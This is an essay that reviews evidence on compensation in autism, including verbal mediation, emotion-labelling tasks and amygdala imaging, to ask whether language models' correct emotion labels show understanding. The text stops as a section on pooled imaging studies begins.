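# Does naming emotions correctly show understanding? Compensation in autism and emotion tests of language models

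## The question and the argument behind it

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are good at naming emotions. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that they beat even psychology students on some tests of working out what people feel. Whether naming an emotion correctly shows any understanding of it is a separate question, and one argument about it draws on clinical psychology. Some studies suggest that autistic people can name other people's emotions correctly by reasoning in words, with a weaker or different emotional response of their own. The argument is that a correct name therefore does not show understanding, whether it comes from a person or a program. Psychologists still disagree about the clinical claim, and the conclusion needs more support than that claim provides.

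In *AIPsy-Affect*, Keeman (2026) presents a scene, written for research on language models, that shows a man's emotion without using any word for it. The man has thrown the statements of his daughter's college fund across the floor. The balance is zero. His brother signed for six withdrawals over nine months, each a little too small to trigger a report. In the week of the last one, the brother sat at the man's table and advised him to save more for the girl. The man keeps reaching for the phone and putting it back.

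A person and a language model are given the same text about a man and asked what he feels. Both correctly answer "anger". What can an observer conclude about whether each of them understands the emotion?

A correct answer shows less than one might expect, even about the person. Her jaw may have tightened when she got to the brother's advice, or she may have remembered a time when someone cheated her. Or she may have reasoned, without feeling much, that a man whose brother has robbed his child on purpose will be angry. Psychology offers a rule for such reasoning. An appraisal is a person's evaluation of an event, for example as harmful, unfair or controllable, and it helps determine which emotion follows. In *Improving Language Models for Emotion Analysis*, Bonard and Cortal (2024) give the example of a mouse in a kitchen: Sam takes it for a threat and is afraid, while Maria takes it for an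 intruder and is angry. They also cite the psychologist Richard Lazarus, who paired anger with a demeaning offence and sadness with an irrevocable loss. The empty fund is a loss and could make the man sad, but anger is the likelier answer because his own brother emptied it while urging him to pay in more. A reader who knows these pairings can work that out without feeling anything herself.

### Autism and compensation

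Autism, or autism spectrum disorder, is a diverse group of conditions related to brain development. The World Health Organization, in *Autism* (2025), describes some degree of difficulty with social interaction and communication, together with traits such as a focus on details, trouble moving from one activity to another and unusual reactions to sensations. It estimates that about 1 in 127 people had autism in 2021. Some autistic people live independently and others need lifelong care, and their intellectual ability ranges from profound impairment to well above average. Because autistic people vary so much, general claims about what they cannot do are nearly always too broad.

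That description does not imply that autistic people lack feelings or are indifferent to the feelings of others. Alexithymia, or difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions, is a separate trait. It is common among autistic people but is not part of the definition of autism, and many autistic people describe their emotions well. In Rutgers' *Getting Autism Right*, autistic adults compare giddiness to "bees" and small joys to a nice coffee in the morning.

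The argument draws on the clinical idea of compensation, which means reaching typical performance by a different cognitive route from the one most people use. Abbott (2018), a science journalist, describes autistic children who get through social situations with scripts and other learned strategies. When the route relies on words and explicit rules, such as "raised brows and open mouth mean surprise", psychologists call it verbal mediation. Similarly, a person who learned German from a grammar book may write the same sentence as a native speaker, but find the right ending by recalling a rule instead of hearing which one is right.

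Researchers who look for compensation in emotion tests often compare two tasks. In emotion labelling, a person chooses or produces the word for an emotion in a face, a voice or a described situation. In emotion matching, the person judges which of several expressions show the same emotion, without having to name it. In *Neural correlates of facial affect processing in children and adolescents with autism*, Wang, Dapretto and colleagues (2004) gave the same volunteers both tasks, using faces. The comparison is useful because only labelling encourages people to use words, although a volunteer could still silently name each face before matching it. The question about the college fund is a labelling task that uses a story instead of a face.

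### What a brain scan measures

Much of the clinical evidence concerns the amygdala, a cluster of small groups of neurons below the cortex. It receives input from several senses and sends signals to the cortex and other regions. Some researchers have treated its activity as a sign of a quick, automatic reaction to a face rather than a reasoned judgement about it. But Jang and Kragel (2025), in *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, note that scientists have described the amygdala's role in emotional and social behaviour in many ways and still lack a single overarching account.

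Researchers mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to observe activity in the amygdala. The scanner measures neural activity indirectly by tracking the oxygen level of the blood, which changes because active neurons alter the blood flow around them. Researchers compare this signal between tasks, or between groups of people doing the same task. The link between the signal and neural activity can be loose. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, found that in about 40% of the small volumes of cortex that responded to a task, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction to the signal. Working out what a person felt from a scan therefore requires two inferences, one from blood to neurons and another from neurons to the feeling.

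### Knowing a feeling and sharing it

The argument depends on a distinction psychologists draw between cognitive empathy, which is working out what someone feels, and affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling or being moved by it. The two usually occur together, but not always. Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship*, point to people with psychopathic traits, who respond less than others do to someone's distress but can still represent what that person thinks and feels. This shows that the two kinds of empathy can be separated in humans, but leaves open whether they are in autism.

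Writers on AI sometimes use the same terms for other things. *From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) defines affective empathy as the capacity to generate an appropriate response to someone's emotional state. A chatbot could have that capacity without feeling anything. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a reply that identifies the user's feeling correctly but conveys no warmth from one that sounds warm but misreads the situation.

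To avoid this, we can call the subject of the argument affective engagement, which means having an emotional response of one's own to another's emotion, in body, feeling or motivation. The definition is deliberately broad because Bonard and Cortal describe a typical emotion as a set of linked changes: an appraisal, a readiness to act, changes in the body and a subjective feeling. Someone who reads about the college fund with a steady pulse but badly wants to help the man is affectively engaged, and so is someone who goes hot with indignation but does nothing. Measuring only one part, such as the pulse, can miss the rest.

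### What a language model learns from

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (roughly a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on enormous amounts of human writing, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. In a common second stage, they use people's comparisons of answers to steer it towards the kind people prefer.

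Fabes and colleagues observe that training data contains, on a vast scale, explicit emotion words alongside other traces of feeling, such as hedging, abruptness, repetition and avoidance. Stories of betrayal also tend to have the word "furious" near them. A model trained on enough of these stories can produce "anger" after the college-fund scene because people have often used that word, or one like it, when writing about such scenes.

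This describes the training, and we can infer less from it about the trained model than people tend to assume. A system might predict text well through loose associations between words (brother, signature, zero balance, anger) or because it has learned something more general about who wronged whom and how people react, and it would give the same answer here in either case.

### The argument from compensation

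With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some autistic people label other people's emotions as accurately as non-autistic people do.
2. They do it by a different route, through words and explicit rules.
3. That route runs without affective engagement.
4. Labelling emotions without affective engagement is not understanding how people feel.
5. Language models label emotions by a comparable route.

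So a language model's accurate labels do not show that it understands how people feel.

The phrase "do not show" has two readings. On the modest reading, nobody can tell from a correct label alone how the labeller arrived at it. On the strong reading, the labeller does not understand. It is easy to argue for one reading and then conclude the other.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough for the modest conclusion. If two groups of people score equally well by different routes, the score doesn't show which route was used, and there is no reason to expect it to do so when a language model takes the test. This argument doesn't depend on what anyone felt or on how many autistic people compensate in this way, since a few clear cases are enough. Although people cite the modest conclusion against language models, it leaves open whether a model's route is shallow. Learning about the route takes other evidence,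 such as the pattern of mistakes or what happens when the test changes.

The strong conclusion needs all five premises. Without premise 3, the autistic labeller may be reasoning in words and feeling for the man at the same time, since putting a rule into words does not stop someone from feeling. Without premise 4, someone who feels nothing might understand perfectly well. Without premise 5, the argument applies only to people, not to the model.

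Premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 are empirical. Premise 1 can be tested with only test scores from groups that are otherwise alike. Premise 2 is harder to test because a route has to be inferred from errors, reaction times, brain activity or people's own accounts of what they do. Premise 3 is harder still, and its word "without" is too strong for the studies that inspired it, which suggest a response that is weaker than usual or different. Researchers disagree even about this weaker claim, as shown by titles such as *Autistic and non-autistic individuals show the same amygdala activity*.

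Premise 5 is also empirical, but it depends on an unstated decision about what counts as comparable. A person applying a verbal rule and a model predicting the next token both work with words, but the strong conclusion requires that both lack affective engagement, because that is what premise 4 says understanding requires. Fabes and colleagues hold that a language model has no emotional machinery at all, rather than blunted emotional machinery. If they are right, one could leave autism out and argue directly that models feel nothing, that understanding requires feeling, and that models therefore do not understand. This different, shorter argument has to establish the absence of feeling independently, and it depends even more on premise 4. The clinical case was supposed to add a real example of accuracy without feeling, which it does only if premise 3 is true.

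Premise 4 is the philosophical one. No experiment could establish it by itself, because it is a claim about what should count as understanding. A related dispute is over whether language models have a theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) traces much of that disagreement to how the participants define the ability. "Understanding" is at least as hard to define. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), Keeman does not claim that models understand emotion "in any phenomenological sense", meaning a sense that involves experience. This leaves room for senses that do not involve it, but if premise 4 is true, none of those would be enough.

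Together with the first three premises, premise 4 also implies that the autistic people they describe do not understand how others feel, although they are right about it as often as anyone else. Suppose one of them reads about the college fund and can say that the man is angry, that the advice at the table made it worse, and that an apology without the money would probably not help. It would be odd to tell her that she has not understood how he feels because her pulse stayed level. Anyone who agrees has to give up premise 3 or premise 4, and therefore the strong conclusion about language models.

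## Compensation in autism: the same answers by another route

There is fairly good evidence for the first premise of the argument from compensation, that some autistic people label emotions as accurately as anyone else. The evidence for the second premise, that they do it through words and explicit rules, comes mostly from small studies, and some of it suggests otherwise.

### What would count as compensation

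Psychologists long used the word "compensation" loosely. When people did better on a test than expected, researchers often guessed that they had compensated. In *Conceptualising compensation in neurodevelopmental disorders*, Livingston and Happé (2017) tried to make this guess testable. They defined compensation as a reduction in the outward signs of a condition while the underlying difficulty remains. This excludes people whose difficulty has gone away and people who developed an ability late and then caught up.

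Researchers studying compensation in autism took dyslexia as their model, because psychologists can measure the underlying difficulty with the sounds of words separately from reading itself. Some dyslexic children become good readers as adults, but their difficulty with sounds reappears when they have to name pictures quickly. Their reading also falls behind other people's when they are short of time or in a noisy room. They seem to rely on other cues, such as a new word's resemblance to a familiar one or the meaning of the rest of the sentence.

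To show the same for emotions, a researcher would need autistic people who score as well as non-autistic people on an ordinary test, some sign that they reach the answer differently, and a version of the test that blocks the workaround and lowers their scores. The high score alone is not enough, because an autistic person may be good at reading faces in the usual way. A low score on the harder version could also come from someone who finds emotions difficult and has no workaround.

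Livingston and Happé also separate shallow from deep compensation. Shallow compensation is like a blind person's white stick, which keeps her from walking into things but gives her nothing like sight. Deep compensation is like echolocation, which lets her build a detailed picture of her surroundings from sound. In social life, laughing at a joke because everyone else is laughing would be shallow, while working out why it was funny, even slowly, would be deeper.

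Livingston and Happé expect shallow compensation to work in a quiet room with a trained assessor, and to fail in fast or ambiguous conversation or when the person is tired or anxious. Someone who compensates this way might reason out the answer when a test asks outright what a character believes. But when the character is about to look for something in the wrong place, that person's eyes would not move there in advance, as other people's do. Deep compensation should be much more robust and perhaps only slow the person down, so a researcher who measured only accuracy could miss it. Livingston and Happé say these predictions still need testing.

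The difference matters because the argument about language models relies mostly on the comparison with a white stick. A person who echolocates knows where the wall is. Similarly, an unusual but equally flexible way of reaching the answer "anger" could be just as good a guide to what someone feels.

### How accurately autistic people label emotions

Researchers usually express the gap between two groups in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual scores spread around their average. *The meaning of significant mean group differences for biomarker discovery*, which compares results from several areas of autism research, gives a gap of 0.8 standard deviations for emotion recognition. The figure comes from one earlier meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others. The groups still overlap a good deal. If scores in both follow a bell curve of the same width, about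 one autistic person in five scores above the non-autistic average.

Masoomi, Saeidi and colleagues (2025), in *Emotion recognition deficits in children and adolescents with autism spectrum disorder*, pooled 13 studies of young people and found a larger gap of 1.29 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval is very wide, from 0.39 to 2.20, because the results of the individual studies vary so much. Perosanz and colleagues report an average score of 4.3 for autistic children and 31.0 for the comparison group, a difference of more than six standard deviations, which is far larger than psychologists normally see. Tracy and colleagues found 77% accuracy in the autistic group and 76% in the comparison group. Masoomi and colleagues also included a study with nine people in each group, although their own rules required at least 15.

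Publication bias may also have inflated the figures. Journals are more likely to publish a study that finds a difference than one that finds none, so a pooled average tends to be too large. Masoomi and colleagues give no estimate that corrects for this.

They also examined speed, which earlier reviews, including Uljarevic and Hamilton's of 2013, had largely left out. The autistic participants took longer to answer, by about half a standard deviation, and the studies agreed much better on this (the interval runs from 0.36 to 0.63). People taking a longer route would probably need extra time, but so would people who are careful or less sure of the answer.

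Intelligence accounts for some of the variation between studies. Keating, Ichijo and Cook (2023) note in *Autistic adults exhibit highly precise representations of others' emotions* that autistic people with average or high IQs often do as well as non-autistic people, while those who also have an intellectual disability tend to do worse than comparison groups of similar IQ or mental age. Training may also matter, since some autistic adults have taken courses in recognising emotions.

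The choice of faces could itself affect test results. Keating, Sowden-Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatching Expressions*, recorded the facial movements of 25 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults as they posed anger, happiness and sadness. The autistic group showed anger more with the mouth and less with the eyebrows, and their smiles involved the eyes less. An autistic person who takes a test made with non-autistic actors may therefore be reading somewhat unfamiliar expressions, and non-autistic people may have the same difficulty reading autistic faces. This mismatch could account for some of what researchers have recorded as a deficit.

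None of this undermines the first premise, which is only about some autistic people. Even a gap of 1.29 would leave about one in ten autistic people above the non-autistic average. But the people the premise is true of mostly have at least average IQs and speak fluently, so what researchers learn about their route may not hold for other autistic people. The evidence is also mostly about faces, and a story like the one about the college fund has none. Lartseva and colleagues point out that researchers have paid comparatively little attention to how autistic people handle emotional language, and that poor scores on faces may come from a general difficulty with faces that has little to do with emotion.

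### Words against faces

A high score could still come from the ordinary route. A conflict test can show which cues people use by presenting two that point to different emotions and seeing which one the person's answer follows. Grossman and colleagues (2000) ran such a test with faces and written words in *Verbal bias in recognition of facial emotions in children with Asperger syndrome*. Asperger syndrome is a former diagnosis that now falls within autism spectrum disorder.

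They tested 13 children and adolescents with that diagnosis and 13 without it, of similar age and verbal IQ. The participants had to recognise simple facial expressions, shown either alone or next to a word. The word could match the face, contradict it or be unrelated to it. For example, a happy face might appear with the word HAPPY or AFRAID.

The two groups did equally well on the plain faces and when the word matched the face or was irrelevant. The Asperger group did significantly worse only when the word contradicted the face, and their wrong answers typically followed the word.

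Grossman and colleagues concluded that the children "may be" using verbal mediation. The children could evidently recognise the expressions, yet they trusted the word over the face when the two disagreed. This would make sense if they normally identify an expression by putting it into words, because a word already on the screen could replace their own.

There are at least two other explanations. One is that the children recognised the faces in the ordinary way but had more trouble ignoring the words. Most people are slow to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue, because they read the word automatically and must then suppress it. A child who finds this harder would make the same mistakes that Grossman and colleagues saw. The results with irrelevant words count against this explanation a little, since those words didn't especially impair the Asperger group's performance.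 But an irrelevant word is not a possible answer to the question, so there is less to suppress.

The other explanation is that the children got somewhat less information from faces, though enough to name a simple expression shown on its own. When a word contradicted the face, the word outweighed this weaker impression. This explanation doesn't require the children to have talked themselves through the faces shown without words.

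The experiment's small size makes it hard to choose between explanations. With 13 people in each group, researchers would miss a real gap of 0.8 standard deviations about half the time, so the equal scores on plain faces are weak evidence of equal skill. The larger problem is that the experimenters supplied the words. The result shows that a written word could sway these children, but not that they came up with their own words when the screen showed none. A more direct test would use plain faces and occupy the children's inner speech, perhaps by having them repeat a syllable aloud. If autistic children then made many more mistakes and the others did not, the case for verbal mediation would be much stronger.

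Stewart, McAdam and colleagues (2013), in *Emotional recognition in ASD from voices and faces*, tested a similar conflict in speech. They played 120 recorded sentences to 11 autistic adults and 14 non-autistic adults with similar vocabulary scores, and asked them to name the emotion in the speaker's voice. The actor's tone matched the words in some recordings, such as "Stop that at once!" said angrily, and conflicted with them in others, such as the same sentence said happily. There were also neutral sentences, such as "He drank a cup of tea", said in various emotional tones, and 25 recordings in which she only hummed.

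The groups did not differ significantly when voice and words agreed, but when the two conflicted, the autistic adults chose the emotion that fitted the words 51% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. The autistic adults were also less accurate on the neutral sentences, the hums and a separate set of photographed faces.

The lower scores on the hums are the most informative result, because a hum contains no words and difficulty ignoring words therefore cannot explain them. These autistic adults seem to have picked up less from tone of voice itself. Relying on the meaning of a sentence would then be sensible, and it worked as long as the meaning was a reliable guide. This fits the pattern Livingston and Happé describe better than the experiment with faces does, in which scores are typical while the workaround is available and lower without it.

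But this workaround differs from the one in the second premise. Someone who hears "Stop that at once!" and answers "anger" is using the speaker's words as evidence, whereas in verbal mediation she would use words to think, for example by describing a rising pitch to herself before deciding what it means. A preference for the words in a conflict test is good evidence that a person does the first, but it doesn't show whether she does the second. Stewart and colleagues also found no significant link between vocabulary and performance on any of their tasks, though with 25 people they could have missed one. They explicitly left open whether people who use such strategies understand what it is for someone else to have an emotion.

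The preference for words is also weaker than short descriptions of this research tend to imply. In *Diminished Medial Prefrontal Activity behind Autistic Social Judgments of Incongruent Information*, Watanabe, Yahata and colleagues (2012) showed 15 autistic and 17 non-autistic men 1.5-second films in which an actor spoke one emotional word. In 40 of the films, the word was pleasant and the face and voice showed disgust, or the other way round. The men had to decide quickly whether the actor was a friend or a foe, and there was no correct answer.

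The non-autistic men went with the face and voice in 26.1 of the 40 films on average, and the autistic men in 23.2, so both groups followed the face and voice more often than the word. Watanabe and colleagues report the difference between the groups as statistically significant, but the averages and standard errors they print give a t value of about 1.3, and significance would need about 2. The autistic men were no slower than the others, although they had to answer within a couple of seconds, which left little time to work through rules. The results show at most that some autistic men may give words slightly more weight.

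### Rules for reading faces

Asking people directly gives better evidence that some do work through rules. Livingston, Shah and Happé (2019), in *Compensatory strategies below the behavioural surface in autism*, collected written accounts from 136 adults who had answered an advertisement. Of these, 58 had an autism diagnosis, 19 considered themselves autistic without one, and the other 59 were in neither group but reported social difficulties. Some participants described something very like a formula, in which a gesture plus a facial expression plus a context equals a particular mental state. A woman in her late twenties with a diagnosis wrote of "systematically storing little patterns in each person and the context" to consult later.

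Many said their strategies were tiring, worked badly under stress and could not keep up when a conversation took an unexpected turn. One man compared using them to speaking a foreign language that never becomes native. Others said the more flexible strategies became "second nature" with time, so a rule that someone first applies deliberately may later become automatic.

He was not autistic, as far as he or anyone else knew. In all three groups, nearly everyone gave examples of simple strategies, and at least 97% gave examples of sophisticated ones. The groups differed in effort, with about 55% of the diagnosed group calling their strategies tiring, compared with 29% of those who neither had a diagnosis nor considered themselves autistic. The survey drew people who already thought they used strategies, and it asked about social life in general, so it cannot show how common rules are or whether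 anyone uses them to pass an emotion test, but it is strong evidence that some autistic people use them.

For faces, the idea is that a person checks an expression against a list of features, such as furrowed brows and fast movement for anger, or a downturned mouth and slow movement for sadness. Keating and colleagues draw on work by Rutherford and McIntosh and by Walsh and colleagues for this idea. The alternative is that a person compares the whole face with a mental picture of what anger usually looks like.

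In a 2023 experiment, Keating, Ichijo and Cook tested people's mental pictures of facial expressions. They reduced actors' faces to moving dots and showed these to 45 autistic and 45 non-autistic adults. In one task, participants turned a dial to speed up or slow down a face until it moved as a typical angry, happy or sad face would. Someone who chooses nearly the same speed each time has a precise picture of how fast that expression moves. In another task, participants adjusted one face until it moved at the same speed as a second face on the screen. Finally, they rated how angry, happy and sad faces looked, and the experimenters scored the ratings for accuracy.

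The autistic adults had more precise pictures than the non-autistic adults, the opposite of what the experimenters had expected. The two groups were about equally accurate, but they seem to have reached their answers differently. Among non-autistic adults, accuracy depended partly on non-verbal reasoning and on the precision of a person's pictures in combination with their skill at matching speeds. Together, these measures explained about a third of the variation in accuracy in that group, but about 1% among autistic adults.

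This is the best evidence so far that equal scores can be reached by different routes, because the scores and the signs of a different route come from the same people doing the same task. It is weaker evidence that the route involves rules. Keating and colleagues hypothesize that the autistic adults may have checked features against a list, and note that the faces stayed on screen for about six seconds, long enough to do so. But none of the tasks tested for rules, and the autistic group kept up even when the movements were unusually fast, slow, faint or exaggerated, so the experimenters never found the point at which a workaround would fail. Another possible explanation for the low figure of 1% is that each autistic participant used a different method, in which case no single ability would predict accuracy across the whole group.

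If people do recognise emotions through words and rules, those with more verbal or general ability should be better at it. Keating and colleagues cite studies in which language skills or mental age predicted how well autistic children recognised emotions, but not how well other children did. Their 2026 study of facial movement also included an emotion test. Non-autistic adults tended to score higher if their own facial movements were consistent. Among autistic adults, only IQ predicted scores, explaining 22.6% of the variation in accuracy.

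This may be evidence that the autistic adults relied more on reasoning than on intuition. But IQ also explained 10.2% of the variation among the non-autistic adults, though this was not statistically significant in a group of that size. The two percentages correspond to correlations of about 0.48 and 0.32. If both run in the same direction, chance could easily produce a difference like that between groups of about 25. Showing that IQ matters more for autistic people would require comparing the two groups directly, not just finding a significant result in one and not the other.

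The short IQ test that Keating and colleagues used in 2026 combines vocabulary with visual puzzles, so it doesn't measure verbal ability alone. In the 2023 experiment, non-verbal reasoning explained almost none of the variation among autistic adults (0.5%) and about a quarter of it among non-autistic adults, and this time the difference between the groups was significant. Together, the two studies could mean that vocabulary, rather than non-verbal reasoning, helps autistic people. Testing this would require measuring the two abilities separately in the same people.

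### When naming is the harder part

If autistic people recognised emotions mainly through words, we would expect them to do best on tasks where words help most. They should be comfortable labelling expressions but might struggle to match two expressions without naming them.

According to Keating and colleagues, many studies that ask people to match emotional expressions find no difference between autistic and non-autistic people, while studies that ask people to name the expressions often find one. They suggest that a person naming an expression may have to compare it with a mental picture, whereas a person matching two faces can see both. If autistic people make less use of their mental pictures, they would have more difficulty with naming than with matching. On this explanation, people fall back on verbal rules when naming is difficult, and the rules sometimes work well enough for autistic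 people to name expressions as accurately as non-autistic people.

Doody and Bull (2013), in *Evidence for Impaired Verbal Identification But Intact Nonverbal Recognition*, studied how people recognize emotion in body postures instead of faces. Participants with Asperger syndrome matched fearful postures as accurately as the comparison group but were significantly less accurate at naming them. Doody and Bull suggest that the participants could tell that the postures showed a distinct emotion but were unsure which one.

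Participants could match postures without recognising any emotion, because two photographs of people with their arms raised in front of them look alike. The result was also narrow, since the Asperger group took longer to match angry postures and the two groups did not differ in accuracy or speed on faces. It would therefore be rash to conclude that autistic people in general recognise emotions without words but struggle to name them. Alexithymia might also have affected the naming.

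Still, Doody and Bull's result is hard to reconcile with the second premise as stated. A verbal route cannot explain in general how autistic people recognise emotions if some of them do worse specifically when they have to produce the word. It remains plausible that some autistic people reach typical scores by a different route and that some use explicit rules at least some of the time, but nobody yet knows how many do or how much of their accuracy depends on it.

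This is enough for the modest conclusion about correct labels, which requires only a different route, verbal or not. The strong conclusion needs more because its last premise compares a language model's route with the autistic person's, and that comparison is tempting largely because both are supposed to rely on words. Someone who correctly pairs two frightened postures but hesitates over what to call them is a poor match for a text-only model, which easily produces the word "fear" but can't see postures.

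## What the amygdala evidence shows

Part of the case for premise 3, that the verbal route runs without affective engagement, comes from brain scans. The argument is that most people's amygdala reacts to a frightened face, whereas an autistic person works out the word "fear" with little response from the amygdala. This supports the premise only if the amygdala responds less in autistic people, working through words is the reason, and a weaker response means that the person feels less. Some scans do show a weaker response, but there is very little evidence that it is related to using words or that it shows what a person feels.

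### The amygdala theory of autism

In 2000 the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen and his colleagues proposed an "amygdala theory" of autism. According to *Intact emotion facilitation for nonsocial stimuli in autism*, the theory is that social development may be unusual in autism because the amygdala and related regions work differently. Baron-Cohen's group had already scanned people's brains while they looked at photographs of eyes and judged what the person pictured was thinking or feeling. The review *Neural correlates of facial recognition deficits in autism spectrum disorder* reports that the amygdala was markedly less active in the autistic group, which had six people.

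According to the amygdala theory, autistic people might find emotions hard to recognise because the amygdala responds too little. The theory doesn't address compensation. The argument from compensation is about autistic people who recognise emotions as accurately as anyone else, and it adds the assumption that their amygdalae also respond too little. If so, they must recognise emotions some other way, and using words is an obvious candidate. But people who score normally might also have amygdalae that respond normally.

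### Matching and labelling in the scanner

Wang and colleagues came closest to testing that assumption, because they scanned the same 12 autistic and 12 typically developing children and adolescents during both matching and labelling. Both groups used similar brain networks, including the prefrontal cortex and the fusiform gyrus, a strip on the underside of the brain that responds strongly to faces.

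During labelling, the autistic and typically developing groups did not differ in their answers or brain activity. During matching, the autistic group had less activity in the fusiform gyrus and more in the precuneus, a region towards the back of the brain's inner surface. Amygdala activity changed with the task's demands in the typically developing group but not in the autistic group.

The groups did not differ while labelling, which is where they should have differed most if people with autism relied on words in place of the amygdala. They differed while matching, which requires no words, and in regions other than the amygdala. Aylward, Kleinhans and colleagues (2008) likewise note that earlier studies of emotion matching had found no difference in the amygdala.

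The remaining finding is that the autistic group's amygdala activity did not change between tasks. It could have been low in both tasks or high in both. If it was high, the autistic children's amygdalae were fully active while they named the emotions on faces, which would contradict the argument. The difference between the groups could also be due to chance, since each group had only 12 people.

An interpretation more favourable to the argument is that the autistic children silently named the faces while matching them, which means they were labelling in both tasks. If so, the amygdala should respond less in autistic people than in others during matching. Wang and colleagues reported no such difference, and researchers have since looked for one in a much larger experiment.

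In *Autistic and non-autistic individuals show the same amygdala activity during emotional face processing*, Langenbach, Grotegerd and colleagues (2024) scanned 72 autistic and 79 non-autistic adults while they matched angry and frightened faces and, for comparison, ellipses. The faces produced a strong amygdala response, which was no weaker in the autistic group. Depression, anxiety and ADHD, which many of the autistic participants had, made no detectable difference.

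Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, so Langenbach and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For the left amygdala, the results were about five times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did. For the right, they were 2.8 times as likely. By a common convention, a factor above 3 is moderate evidence, so the evidence for no difference is moderate for the left amygdala and just short of moderate for the right. The volunteers could also have easily done the task without thinking about emotion. They had to find the photograph identical to the one at the top of the screen, and they could have done that by comparing hairstyles.

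Wang and colleagues suggested that "high-functioning" autistic people may be relatively unimpaired in judging basic emotions deliberately but still process faces differently at an automatic level. The claim about deliberate judgement may be too general, since Leung and colleagues (2021), who pooled many behavioural studies, also found that the difficulty lay in verbal tasks.

The weaker fusiform response also needs careful interpretation. *Neurodiversity in the brain* reports that the exact location of some face-responsive regions varies more among autistic people than among others. Averaging activity at one fixed location can therefore underestimate how strongly each person responds. Ammons, Winslett and Kana (2021), in *Neural responses to viewing human faces in autism spectrum disorder*, found that autistic people do consistently activate the left fusiform gyrus when they look at faces.

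### Naming an emotion quiets the amygdala in other people too

Wang and colleagues took their design from work on non-autistic adults. Hariri and colleagues reported in 2000 that the amygdala responded when people matched angry or frightened faces, and responded less when they chose a word for the same expressions. Psychologists call putting a feeling into words "affect labelling", and many think it helps people cope with bad experiences.

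Amygdala activity might fall during labelling simply because reading and choosing any word distracts people from the face. *Putting Feelings Into Words* (Lieberman, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2007) therefore compared affect labelling with other ways of processing the same pictures. In an article from UCLA, Lieberman explains that the amygdala's response falls when people attach the word "angry" to a face but not when they attach the name "Harry". The effect seems to depend on naming the emotion.

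Only the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, on the lower outer side of the frontal lobe, became more active during affect labelling. When it was more active, the amygdala tended to be less active, and activity in the medial prefrontal cortex statistically accounted for this link. Lieberman and colleagues suggest that the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex reduces amygdala activity through the medial prefrontal cortex. This is plausible, but a correlation between regions cannot show which one acts on the other.

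Hariri, Lieberman and their colleagues found that amygdala activity falls when non-autistic people name an emotion, the same pattern that is attributed to autistic people in the argument. In Wang's experiment, amygdala activity changed with the task only in the typically developing children. If low amygdala activity during labelling showed a lack of understanding, most people would understand an angry face less when they called it angry.

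Lieberman compares naming a feeling to hitting the brakes on an emotional response, and thinks it may make people feel less angry or sad. If he is right, a labelling task is a poor test of anyone's emotional engagement.

### Weaker and stronger responses

Researchers have also compared autistic and non-autistic people without asking them to label anything. Ashwin, Baron-Cohen and colleagues (2006), in *Differential activation of the amygdala and the 'social brain' during fearful face-processing*, scanned 13 autistic men, 12 of them diagnosed with Asperger syndrome, and 13 non-autistic men. The men saw neutral, slightly frightened and very frightened faces, and pressed a button whenever a picture appeared. The left amygdala was more active in the non-autistic men. Their amygdala activity also varied with how frightened the faces were, while the autistic men's did not.

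The argument depends on this weaker amygdala response, but the response is hard to explain by verbal mediation. No one had asked the men to judge or name an emotion. Verbal mediation could explain the result only if the autistic men had kept silently naming the faces for eight minutes while pressing a button.

Sato, Kochiyama and colleagues (2019), in *Atypical Amygdala–Neocortex Interaction During Dynamic Facial Expression Processing in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, found something similar with 31 people in each group. Participants saw films of faces turning angry or happy, but were asked only to watch for a red cross. The amygdala and several other regions responded less in the autistic group. In a statistical model of how the regions affect one another, the amygdala also appeared to have less influence on the cortex in that group. Moving faces may bring out a difference that Langenbach and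 colleagues could not see with photographs. But Sato and colleagues compared the faces with scrambled images, so the difference could reflect responses to faces in general rather than to emotion.

People can also respond less to a face because they are looking at a different part of it. In *Gaze fixation and the neural circuitry of face processing* (2005), Dalton and colleagues tracked gaze during two scanning experiments, with 14 and 16 autistic participants. The longer the autistic participants looked at the eyes, the more active their amygdala and fusiform gyrus were.

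Two explanations fit this correlation. The eyes may show much of a facial expression, so people who look at them less have less to respond to. Or eye contact may cause an unpleasantly strong reaction in some autistic people, who learn to look away. If so, a low average amygdala response could come from people who react too strongly to faces.

Lassalle, Asberg Johnels and colleagues (2017) scanned 27 autistic and 21 non-autistic people, placing a cross between the eyes of each face for them to look at. In a set of brain regions involved in social perception and emotion, the autistic group responded more strongly to fear, at least when the faces were faintly frightened. Ashwin and colleagues had found a weaker response. Lassalle and colleagues suggest that autistic people may avoid eye contact to manage strong feelings.

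Controlling attention can have a similar effect. Langenbach and colleagues list studies by Monk, Weng and Kleinhans among those that found stronger amygdala responses in autism. Monk and colleagues showed 12 autistic and 12 non-autistic adults pairs of faces, one neutral and the other often emotional. An asterisk then replaced one face, and participants pressed a button to show which side it was on. People tend to respond faster when the asterisk appears where they were already attending, so their speed shows which face had their attention. The two groups attended to the emotional faces about equally, but the autistic group had a stronger response in the right amygdala. However, 11 of the 12 autistic participants were taking psychiatric medication.

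The length of the scan may also matter. The amygdala usually responds less as a person sees more faces, an effect called habituation. Kleinhans and colleagues showed neutral faces to 19 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults in two runs, a few minutes apart. The groups responded about equally in the first run. By the second, the response had faded more in the non-autistic group, so the left amygdala was more active in the autistic group. Among the autistic adults, those whose response faded least had the greatest social difficulties. Kleinhans and colleagues note that earlier scans of about five to eight minutes tended to show weaker responses in autism, while one of nearly 14 minutes showed stronger responses.

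### Pooling the studies

Most of these experiments are too small to settle much alone. Several groups have pooled their results by collecting the brain coordinates where autistic and non-autistic people differed and checking whether those coordinates cluster in any region more than expected by chance.
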